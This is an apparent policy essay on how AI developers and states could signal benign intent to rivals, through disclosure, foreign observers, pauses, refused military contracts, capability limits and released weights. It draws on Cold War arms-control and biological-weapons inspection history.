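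A government considering sabotage could also use the list of sites to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway, so publishing their addresses reveals little. It would be more useful to an attacker to know which site trains the flagship model and where the bottlenecks are.

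Daley fears that these concerns could reinforce one another. A developer that worries about espionage publishes less, and the remaining uncertainty leads the rival to demand more information, which worries the developer further. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that can separate the fact a rival needs from everything else the data might reveal, and that let the monitored party check what others collected and kept. It is still unknown whether such systems could withstand a hostile state.

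Commercial secrecy may matter more than any weakness in the instruments. If half of the seventy benign developers refused to publish because competitors would learn too much, the receiver would see thirty-five accounts from benign developers and fifteen from strategic senders. The chance that a published account came from a strategic sender would then be 30 per cent, the same as the receiver's estimate before anyone published.

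## Admitting foreign observers

A developer that will not publish its secrets might still show them to a few foreign observers, who could read contracts, question engineers and then publish only a short conclusion. How much this would deter a strategic sender depends on who the observers are, what they may see, how often they return and who controls their report.

### Who comes

A rival government is most likely to believe its own officials, who know what it fears and report to it directly. But they are also the observers the host has most reason to distrust. According to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), American and Soviet arms control inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

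Observers from a third state, such as Switzerland or Brazil, would worry the host less. But few such countries have many people who have trained a very large model, and either great power could pressure them. Independent evaluators, the companies and nonprofits that test AI models, know the technology best, but most work in the sender's country or an allied one.

Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without releasing all the evidence, and that the two sides could share information gradually as trust grows. Brundage also thinks that armed forces may eventually test one another's AI systems directly, but wants to start with trials on commercial systems.

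### What they may see

A foreign expert who sat in the control room for the ten weeks it takes to train a flagship model would see the model's prediction errors fall, chips fail and engineers replace them. The expert would see the same things whether the owner planned to sell the model to accountants or give it to the air force, because a general model learns from much the same text and code in either case. Radar recordings or battle plans in the training data would suggest a military purpose, but anyone with a strategic aim could save that material for fine-tuning, after the expert had left.

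Other kinds of access provide better evidence for some of the five claims inside "no strategic aim".

| What observers may see | Claim it best supports | How a strategic sender could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | No hidden project, but only at the sites they visit | Use another building |
| Computing logs | The owner uses its compute as stated | Give the weights to a ministry that has its own chips |
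| Models, including unreleased ones | No military model, among those on show | Show a different version |
| Contracts | Nobody is building the model for the armed forces | Sign a classified contract or sell through another company |
| Staff | No hidden project and no military model | Confine the work to a small, loyal team |
| Any of these, repeatedly | Nothing changes unnoticed | End the visits on a pretext |

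None of this access can settle the remaining claim, about coercion, although interviews might uncover existing plans.

Contracts probably give observers the most evidence relative to the secrets a sender must reveal. A lawyer could read a developer's government contracts in a few days without learning anything about how it trains its models. The developer would have to reveal prices and customers, and it would need official permission to show anything classified. If the government refused, the observers could at least report that classified contracts existed.

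### How often they come, and who controls the report

Suppose secret military work would occupy a data centre for ten weeks of the year, and observers would certainly notice it if they came during those weeks. One unannounced visit on a random date would have a 19 per cent chance of exposing the work. Four visits would have a 57 per cent chance and twelve a 92 per cent chance. But if the work were a one-week fine-tuning job, twelve visits would have only a 21 per cent chance. Observers who can also check reliable logs for the weeks between visits need to come much less often.

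Governments might not use this kind of calculation to choose the number of visits. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

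Control over the observers' report matters as much as their access. If the host can edit the report, a reader cannot tell whether the observers found nothing or the host deleted what they found. The host could instead agree in advance to a few sentences that the observers may publish unaltered, such as "We found no contract to adapt this model for the armed forces." The host would then know what information it was disclosing, and the rival would notice if an expected sentence was missing.

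### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse inspections that might benefit both sides. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Access thorough enough to reassure the inspector may therefore be too dangerous for the host.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret, and the other may respond with war or by arming too. The first state decides for itself whether to open up to monitoring, much as a sender acting alone would, though it receives its reward for restraint through a deal. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward that the state loses if others learn it has cheated, *G* is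 what it gains by arming successfully instead of being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If we ignore a small discount for delay, the state keeps its word when

(*λ* + *d*(1 − *λ*)) *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 40, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring has to detect at least 31 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 40 per cent, monitoring has to detect at least 92 per cent. AI is closer to the second case, since a developer can hand over a finished model in an afternoon. These rates apply only if everyone finds out as soon as an attempt succeeds. If a ministry could keep its copy of a model secret unless the monitoring found it, the required rates would rise to 45 and 95 per cent.

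Openness also has an upper limit. Suppose monitoring that detects more than 60 per cent of attempts to cheat would reveal so much that the other state would do better to attack than to keep the peace. If arming is slow, any detection rate between 31 and 60 per cent satisfies both sides, but if arming is fast, no rate does. Coe and Vaynman show that without this upper limit a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could open up further.

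A state that refuses access for fear of espionage can be suspected of hiding weapons programmes, as Iraq was. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its programmes before, and the agencies concluded that they were still active. A developer that turns observers away could likewise be protecting something other than a military project.

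The trade-off is less severe when the site holds few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a country that has a free press and leaves the relevant sites to civilian firms with one whose military runs those sites and whose government conceals much of national life. An American AI company looks more like the first case, so it should be able to admit visitors more safely than a laboratory close to the Chinese state. But several American developers now supply classified networks, and a rival that learned their training methods could use them to catch up.

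As a remedy, Vaynman suggests "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what a monitoring tool collects and confirm that the tool stays within the limit. A camera with a few fixed resolutions offers more of this control than one that records everything. An AI developer could let observers query its logs through a terminal that accepts only agreed questions. The host can't limit what human visitors see and remember in the same way, which is a reason to keep them away from research staff's screens and have them spend their time on documents.

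### How better monitoring can increase doubt

The cycle of secrecy and suspicion that Daley fears for published data also applies to visits. When a host restricts access, people in the rival country who oppose the arrangement can use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive visits, which make the host more afraid of espionage.

Better technology may not break this cycle, because AI that helps an inspector spot a forbidden training run can also uncover the host's other secrets. The host may therefore offer less data as the inspector's tools improve.

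Some of the doubts will be reasonable. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that it was physically possible to muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Experts disagreed about how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs. Opponents of AI visits could make similar arguments about a second data centre or a copied model. Daley therefore wants independent teams to test such evasions against threat models that both sides have accepted in advance. The tests would make it harder to treat every imaginable evasion as equally likely, though they would not end the argument.

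Daley's cycle is a forecast about an agreed US–Chinese system, which nobody has yet run. A sender acting alone can also refuse demands for more access than it considers safe, but its rival may then remain suspicious.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. This radar was far inland and faced across thousands of kilometres of the Soviet Union. Moscow said that it would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. Some American officials feared that it would direct interceptors during a nuclear war.

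In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic members of Congress tour the radar station for several hours with advisers and a journalist. The visitors took hundreds of photographs. The station was unfinished and lacked the protection against nuclear blast that a radar meant to manage a nuclear battle would need. They concluded that it was very unlikely to have that purpose.

The Reagan administration continued to call the radar a violation. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was one. Later Russian accounts indicate that the radar was built for early warning and that planners chose the site because building further north would have cost more. The visitors were therefore right to dismiss the most alarming explanation, even though their hosts' explanation was false.

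They could judge this because a radar's design limits what it can do, and strengthening the building later would have been slow and easy to notice. A general AI model has no equivalent feature. The nearest equivalents are the classified networks that the model connects to, the military data that engineers use to fine-tune it, and the contracts that its owner has signed, all of which are outside the training run.

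### Visits to biological sites in the 1990s

Biological laboratories are a closer parallel to AI because much of their equipment can serve civilian or military purposes. In 1989 the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a large germ weapons programme hidden inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In January 1991 a British and American team toured four of its institutes. The hosts limited what the visitors could see and maintained that the work was defensive. But at the Vector institute in Siberia, a laboratory worker revealed that staff were working with smallpox, although under international rules the only Soviet laboratory supposed to hold the virus was in Moscow.

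That December a Soviet team visited four American sites. One member was Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, who later emigrated to the United States and took the name Ken Alibek. By his own account, the tour convinced him that the United States had no offensive programme, but officials in Moscow wanted a report that concluded the opposite.

In September 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet programme, the three governments agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Western teams saw more Russian sites over the next two years, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The governments then had to agree on rules for military laboratories, but Russia insisted on strict reciprocity and the talks stalled.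 The visits had ended by the mid-1990s, and the Russian military laboratories that most worried Western governments stayed closed to visitors.

The terms of access were generous, but they excluded the most important sites. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake by opening their commercial data centres while the armed forces' own computing stayed closed to observers. The American drug industry also feared that the visits would expose its trade secrets, and it later resisted proposals for routine inspections.

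### The Lugar laboratory in Georgia

In autumn 2018, Russian officials accused the United States of developing biological weapons at the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Georgia that the United States had paid for. That November, Georgia admitted 22 experts from 17 countries for two days. They toured the building, read documents and interviewed staff. They reported that the laboratory was highly transparent and that they found nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes.

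Georgia had invited Russia, but no Russian experts came. Russia repeated its accusations in later years and made similar ones about laboratories in Ukraine. There is little sign that the visit changed any government's mind, since most of the experts came from countries that had not believed the accusations.

A visit cannot persuade a government that finds the accusation useful or has already decided that observers will see only what the host wants. The invitation might still influence neutral countries, which can see that the accuser declined it. For an American AI developer, those countries might include India or Brazil. Their opinion would matter if Beijing wanted diplomatic support for action against the developer, but it would do little to calm Beijing's fears.

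### Outside testers at AI companies

Foreign officials already test American AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines what new models can do and how well their safeguards hold. In late 2024 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart. The minister Chris Elmore told MPs on 3 December 2026 that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

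The developers choose whether to take part. Three months before Elmore's answer, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A rival that relied on such tests would not know whether a developer had skipped one because of a commercial disagreement, a tight release schedule or something worse.

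Capability tests also show little about a developer's purpose. A finding by the institute that a model could break into foreign computer networks would alarm a rival whatever the developer intended, and even if the model could not, the rival might still worry about the next version. Brundage noted some time ago that no pre-deployment test had come close to the standard needed to show that a developer was benign, and warned that a laboratory could mislead auditors by choosing which model to show them.

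METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had much deeper access. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

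METR also spent eleven weeks, from August to October, investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR access to its training metrics, its compute figures for each area of training, the test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not try the unreleased models itself for this study, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

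This access let METR compare a public statement with a private one. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic said the true figure was plausibly above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. A foreign observer with similar access might catch a developer that understated its military work.

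METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and withheld from the public a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

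A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, in a letter of the same title). If Anthropic hesitates to show this evidence to the parliament of a friendly country, it is very unlikely to show it to the Chinese government, which could pass it to Anthropic's competitors.

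METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and was not looking for a strategic aim either. A sender with a strategic aim could have opened the same records and received the same assessment. METR concluded that the models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, which might even make a rival more anxious, because it suggests there is less time to respond.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because the companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Claims about the purpose of training have the same problem unless the developer words them narrowly enough for observers to test.

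### Observers from the sender's allies

Chinese officials have reason to discount both groups of testers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government that shares intelligence with the United States. METR is a partner of that institute, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. These ties make METR look well qualified in Washington or London, but Chinese officials could see it as part of the Western camp because of them.

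In the running example, suppose that every sender admits the observers, who would find a military project 80 per cent of the time if there were one. If they always reported what they found, a strategic sender would get a clean report only 20 per cent of the time, while a benign sender would always get one. A benign sender would therefore be five times as likely as a strategic one to get a clean report, which is above the ratio of 3.9 needed to reassure a receiver who expects AI to be decisive.

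If the receiver thinks that allied observers would keep quiet about half of what they found, it should expect a strategic sender to get a clean report 60 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. That would still satisfy the more sceptical receiver in the earlier example, who needed 1.3. The ratio would reach 3.9 only if the receiver were about 93 per cent sure that the observers would report what they found.

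Observers can earn some of that confidence by publishing findings that their hosts dislike. METR did this when its review questioned Anthropic's account of its own progress, but that is evidence only of independence from a company. METR has not had to decide in public whether to expose an American military project against the US government's wishes, and a Chinese analyst would reasonably want to know what it would do.

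A sender could instead let the rival nominate one member of the team. That person would not need to see the training code or the research data that Anthropic redacted. If they could read the contracts and interview staff privately, the other observers would find it much harder to suppress a discovery, and the developer would give away few technical secrets.

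## Giving up speed, contracts or capabilities

A sender can also try to reassure a rival by giving something up now, such as time, a contract or exclusive control of a model. Spending money proves little, because a strategic sender would be willing to pay more than a benign one to avoid an attack. A sacrifice is better evidence if it also destroys part of what a strategic sender hopes to gain.

The earlier payoffs give a rough idea of how large that part must be. Either kind of sender loses 10 if there is a war now, and a strategic one gains 50 from dominance. In this example, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of attacking a sender that gives up nothing, and will not attack one that makes a sacrifice costing 2 in lost business. A benign sender makes the sacrifice, because it loses 2 instead of an expected 3. A strategic sender can expect 32 if it gives up nothing (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 10), and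 48 if it copies the benign sender and the sacrifice leaves its prospects of dominance intact (50 − 2). It will refuse only if the sacrifice removes more than 16 of the 50, or about a third.

If the rival were certain to attack any sender that refused, a strategic sender would give up any chance of dominance to avoid the war. The rival would then learn nothing about the sender's aims, but it would be safe.

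| Sacrifice | What any sender loses | How it could reverse course | What a strategic sender would also lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing training | Time against competitors | Restart the run | Part of its lead, if research really stops |
| Refusing military work | Contracts and official goodwill | Sign a contract | Its most direct route to military influence |
| Leaving out dangerous capabilities | Useful abilities close to the dangerous ones | Train the model further | The abilities it wants, unless it keeps another version |
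| Withholding a finished model | Sales | Release it | Very little |
| Releasing model weights | Sales, and control over misuse | Impossible for that model | Its exclusive hold on what the model can do |

### Slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November to bring this about. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes one of the proposals in full. It would set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

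Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters have estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, models how quickly AI could take over AI research. It expects a 60- to 90-day wait to postpone the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if developers kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay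 would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their figures don't independently support Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point, which would bring the total wait to twelve weeks.

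A six-week delay may therefore be expensive for a company with close competitors even if a strategic sender loses almost nothing by it. If the forecasts are roughly right, the delay removes far less than a third of the value of a decisive lead. A leader that stopped all its research until its rival caught up would give up what a strategic sender wants most, but Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

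### Why a pause is hard to interpret

A rival that learns of a halted training run cannot easily tell why the developer halted it. The run may have failed, or the developer may be waiting for new chips or better data. The developer may also have moved its chips to experiments, paying customers or a ministry, and the site would then use about as much electricity as before.

Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's delay, but outsiders have only the company's word for that. One of the delay's main purposes was to gain time to secure the model's weights. China's intelligence services are among the most likely to steal an American model, so officials in Beijing might see the delay mainly as an effort to keep the weights from China.

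A developer could make its pause easier to interpret by announcing in advance when it would begin, what the chips would do in the meantime, and what would end it. Observers could then check the logs. But even a fully verified pause would show only that the developer had stopped for now, since it could restart the run within days.

A pause might even make relations more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. A faster, more transparent race might shorten that period. In the same volume, Brundage takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that racing gives companies and governments a reason to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is strongest against an unexplained pause, because the extra months would add much less uncertainty if the developer let outsiders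 see what it was doing.

### Restraint for safety and restraint for a rival

Amodei wants to slow down because people could lose control of AI, criminals and terrorists could misuse it, and it could disrupt the economy. These reasons do not address a foreign government's fear that American AI will do exactly what the American government wants. Better control over a model makes an accident less likely, but it also makes the model more useful to a state that intends to coerce others.

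A pause for safety would also end once the developer was satisfied with its safeguards, whereas a pause meant to reassure a rival would have to last until the rival felt secure. In his September plan, Amodei proposed coordinating with China on AI safety while continuing to limit chip exports to it. Someone who fears both accidents and Chinese dominance could consistently support both policies, but Beijing would not see this as an offer to give up the American lead.

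Lifland's proposal comes closer to using restraint as reassurance. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American developers would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would show Beijing that the United States was serious about a deal, but not how the United States would use a decisive lead if there were no deal.

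A pause for safety can still help a rival that is mainly worried about time, because a real slowdown by the leader gives the rival longer to catch up or prepare its defences, whatever the leader's motive.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer can give up military contracts, which leave better records than a pause does. The most expensive recent case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

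In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too.

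Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department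 of War*).

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the original agreement. That is good evidence that the company meant what it said about the two uses it refused, but it does little to show that foreign countries have nothing to fear from Claude. One restriction protected only Americans, and the other largely reflected a judgement that present models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might yet prove critical to national defence, and repeated an offer to help make them reliable. As of January 2026, the terms for military users also allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

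In the same statement, Anthropic also said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It described this as defending America's lead in AI, and said it believed in using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". Chinese officials could reasonably treat the cutoff as a costly signal of hostility.

CSET warns that signals can be costly by accident, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. Anthropic's refusal was part of an argument with the Pentagon, in front of the American public, about what the US government should do. Anthropic was not trying to reassure China, and a foreign ministry would be wrong to read the refusal that way.

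Foreign officials could learn more from how the US government behaved. Before the deadline, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin found that the department kept seeking a contract immediately after it blacklisted the company. A state that badly wants a model may try to force the developer to provide it, and it can also buy from competitors, as the Pentagon did.

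A developer that refused all military work would make a more informative sacrifice, because a company that wanted to help its government dominate other states would lose its main way to do so, while one that only wanted to sell software would lose some customers. But the refusal would be evidence only about the company, and a new chief executive could reverse it by signing a contract.

### Leaving out dangerous capabilities

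A developer could instead offer a foreclosure guarantee by building only models that cannot do what the rival fears. Patell and Guest explain why this is so difficult.

Dangerous abilities often appear as a by-product of general improvement, so the developer has to remove or suppress them. They can be hard to separate from useful abilities. In 2026, for example, models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A developer that wanted to rule out such discoveries would probably have to make its models worse at mathematics and at checking software for flaws, skills that many customers pay for.

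Removing the ability to design weapons would not be enough either. A model that speeds up research in general may help invent a material or sensor that engineers then use in a weapon without its further help. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude a great deal of useful science.

Models also help to build their successors. A harmless model could help build a dangerous one, unless it and each later model refused to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make that refusal last through many generations of models. Patell and Guest add that a technique for doing so would be dangerous too, because people need to be able to correct a model's goals if they turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also make malicious goals permanent.

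Special chips might one day enforce limits on what a model can do, but the technology could take several years to develop. Accepting such limits would hurt a strategic sender much more than a benign one if the rival could verify them. Without verification, a strategic sender could show the world a limited model, keep a full one for its armed forces and lose almost nothing. The developer's own government may object too. The majority in the Washington appeals court accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A model designed to refuse orders to coerce another country would make that concern more serious.

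### Withholding a finished model

Developers usually give safety as the reason for holding a model back. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news and spam. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Mythos, but gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

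Withholding such a model may seem more threatening to a rival government than releasing it, even though it looks like restraint to the public. Once a model is on sale, foreign analysts can often test it, learn how strong it is and prepare defences against it. Their own companies may also be able to use it, unless the developer bars them. If the developer withholds the model, rivals lose most of these opportunities, but the developer can still use it for research and the developer's government may be able to get access. By August 2026 the US government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

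A developer that withholds a capability gives up sales, but one with a strategic aim might gladly accept that to keep the capability to itself. Withholding can therefore make a strategic aim look slightly more likely, even when the developer's safety reasons are genuine.

Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a developer could sell a new model but not use it to improve later ones. This would limit the internal use that worries a rival most, but outsiders would need good records of the developer's research to know that it was waiting.

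A developer that must withhold a model for safety could make this less alarming by disclosing that the model exists, describing in general terms what it can do and naming the organisations that have access. If the model finds flaws in software used worldwide, the developer could send fixes to foreign users as quickly as to American ones. The most persuasive step would be to deny its own government any access the public does not have, but few governments would tolerate that.

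### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives its rivals a copy they can study and run without permission. Publishing the weights is the only one of the five sacrifices that nobody can undo. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists technology-sharing as one of the inducements that could make a rival prefer peace to an attack.

A strategic sender that releases the weights of the world's best model gives up much of its lead, while a benign sender loses only revenue. This difference exists only if the sender is in the lead and is not keeping a better model in reserve. Even then, a leader might still be well ahead a year later, because the weights do not include the chips needed to run millions of copies or the methods and staff needed to train the next model.

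Many benign developers would refuse to release their models' weights, for good reasons. If a foreign ministry can download the weights, so can a terrorist or a criminal, who can then remove any safeguards. Releasing a more dangerous model would do more to reassure a rival about the balance of power, but the safety case for keeping that model closed is also stronger.

Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their best models. DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI have similar policies. The Chinese government has encouraged this, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang offered to share China's AI with other countries, particularly poorer ones. An optimistic American analyst could take the releases as evidence that China is not trying to monopolise a decisive technology.

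Ordinary business reasons explain Chinese developers' open model releases at least as well. Foreign companies that would never send their data to a server in China can run an open model on their own machines. Chinese developers have had trouble getting enough advanced chips, so they benefit when customers use someone else's. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and demand for it grows as more people use AI. A free model attracts engineers and puts pressure on American competitors to lower their prices.

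China also gave up little strategic advantage with the releases, because most came from developers that were behind the American leaders. A developer that is behind has no lead to give away, and it may hope to weaken the leader by making advanced AI cheap. An American receiver should therefore change its estimate of China's aims only slightly. It would learn more if a Chinese developer overtook its American competitors and kept publishing its best work. If the developer stopped publishing at that point, Washington would have an early warning, but a less reliable one than it might seem, because a company with a better product also has commercial reasons to start charging for it.

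### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States once gave up a whole class of weapons in biology, another dual-use field. It had begun developing them during the Second World War. Scientists did most of the research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the agents.

On 25 November 1969, after a months-long review, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other states did. It would dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

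The government largely carried this out. It destroyed the stocks between 1971 and 1973. The production plant at Pine Bluff became a civilian centre for research on toxic substances, and many of the laboratories at Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. The army kept a medical laboratory at Fort Detrick for defensive work. The government gave up more by converting these sites than it would by converting a data centre from military work to cancer research. Restoring a weapons plant would have taken money, specialists and time, whereas the data centre would still have the same chips.

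The United States gave up little military power when it renounced biological weapons. They act slowly and are hard to control, and many officials doubted that they would ever use them. American nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Washington also had a selfish reason to discredit a cheap weapon that poorer countries might otherwise build. An aggressive American government would have had nearly the same reasons to renounce biological weapons, so the decision was weak evidence of peaceful intentions in general, though it should have been stronger evidence that the United States no longer had a biological weapons programme.

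Many in the Soviet Union did not accept even that. Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that Soviet specialists thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better, even though about 2,200 researchers and technicians had lost their jobs. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Over the next two years the Soviet leadership greatly expanded its secret programme and created Biopreparat as its civilian cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

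Disbelief was probably only part of the cause. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and leading biologists saw military money as a way to catch up with the West in genetics. Soviet leaders could also have believed Nixon and expanded the programme anyway, because they would have a monopoly if the United States had really disarmed. Giving up a capability may therefore tempt an ambitious rival, even though it may reassure a frightened one.

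American agencies also weakened the signal. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that American counter-intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret biological programme continued, even though Nixon had truthfully said it was over.

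To make its renunciation credible, the United States therefore first had to stop any such deception and have someone outside the agencies check that they had obeyed the order. The Soviets suspected that the work had moved elsewhere, so tours of the converted laboratories would not have been enough. The United States could have admitted Soviet specialists to its remaining defensive laboratories, helped them trace the specialised equipment, and let them interview some of the 2,200 people who had lost their jobs. A secret programme of any size would have needed many of those people, and it would have been hard to invent false careers for them all.

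Even that might have failed, because the Soviet officers and scientists best qualified to judge the evidence ran a programme whose main justification would have disappeared if they had accepted it. Alibek's favourable view of the American sites in 1991 met the same resistance in Moscow.

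## Binding future conduct and separating military from civilian systems

A sender can reverse almost any sacrifice given time. A rival that worries about the sender's next leaders, or about what the present ones will do once they are stronger, therefore needs protection that will still work then. The sender could place valuable property where someone else can seize it, leave its data centres exposed to sabotage, or build machines that cannot do what the rival fears. It could also keep its military AI visibly separate from its civilian systems, so that outsiders would notice a change of purpose.

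### Chips as a deposit

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with an independent third party, and would forfeit them if it broke its promise. This requires a third party willing to hold the assets, but not the rival's agreement.

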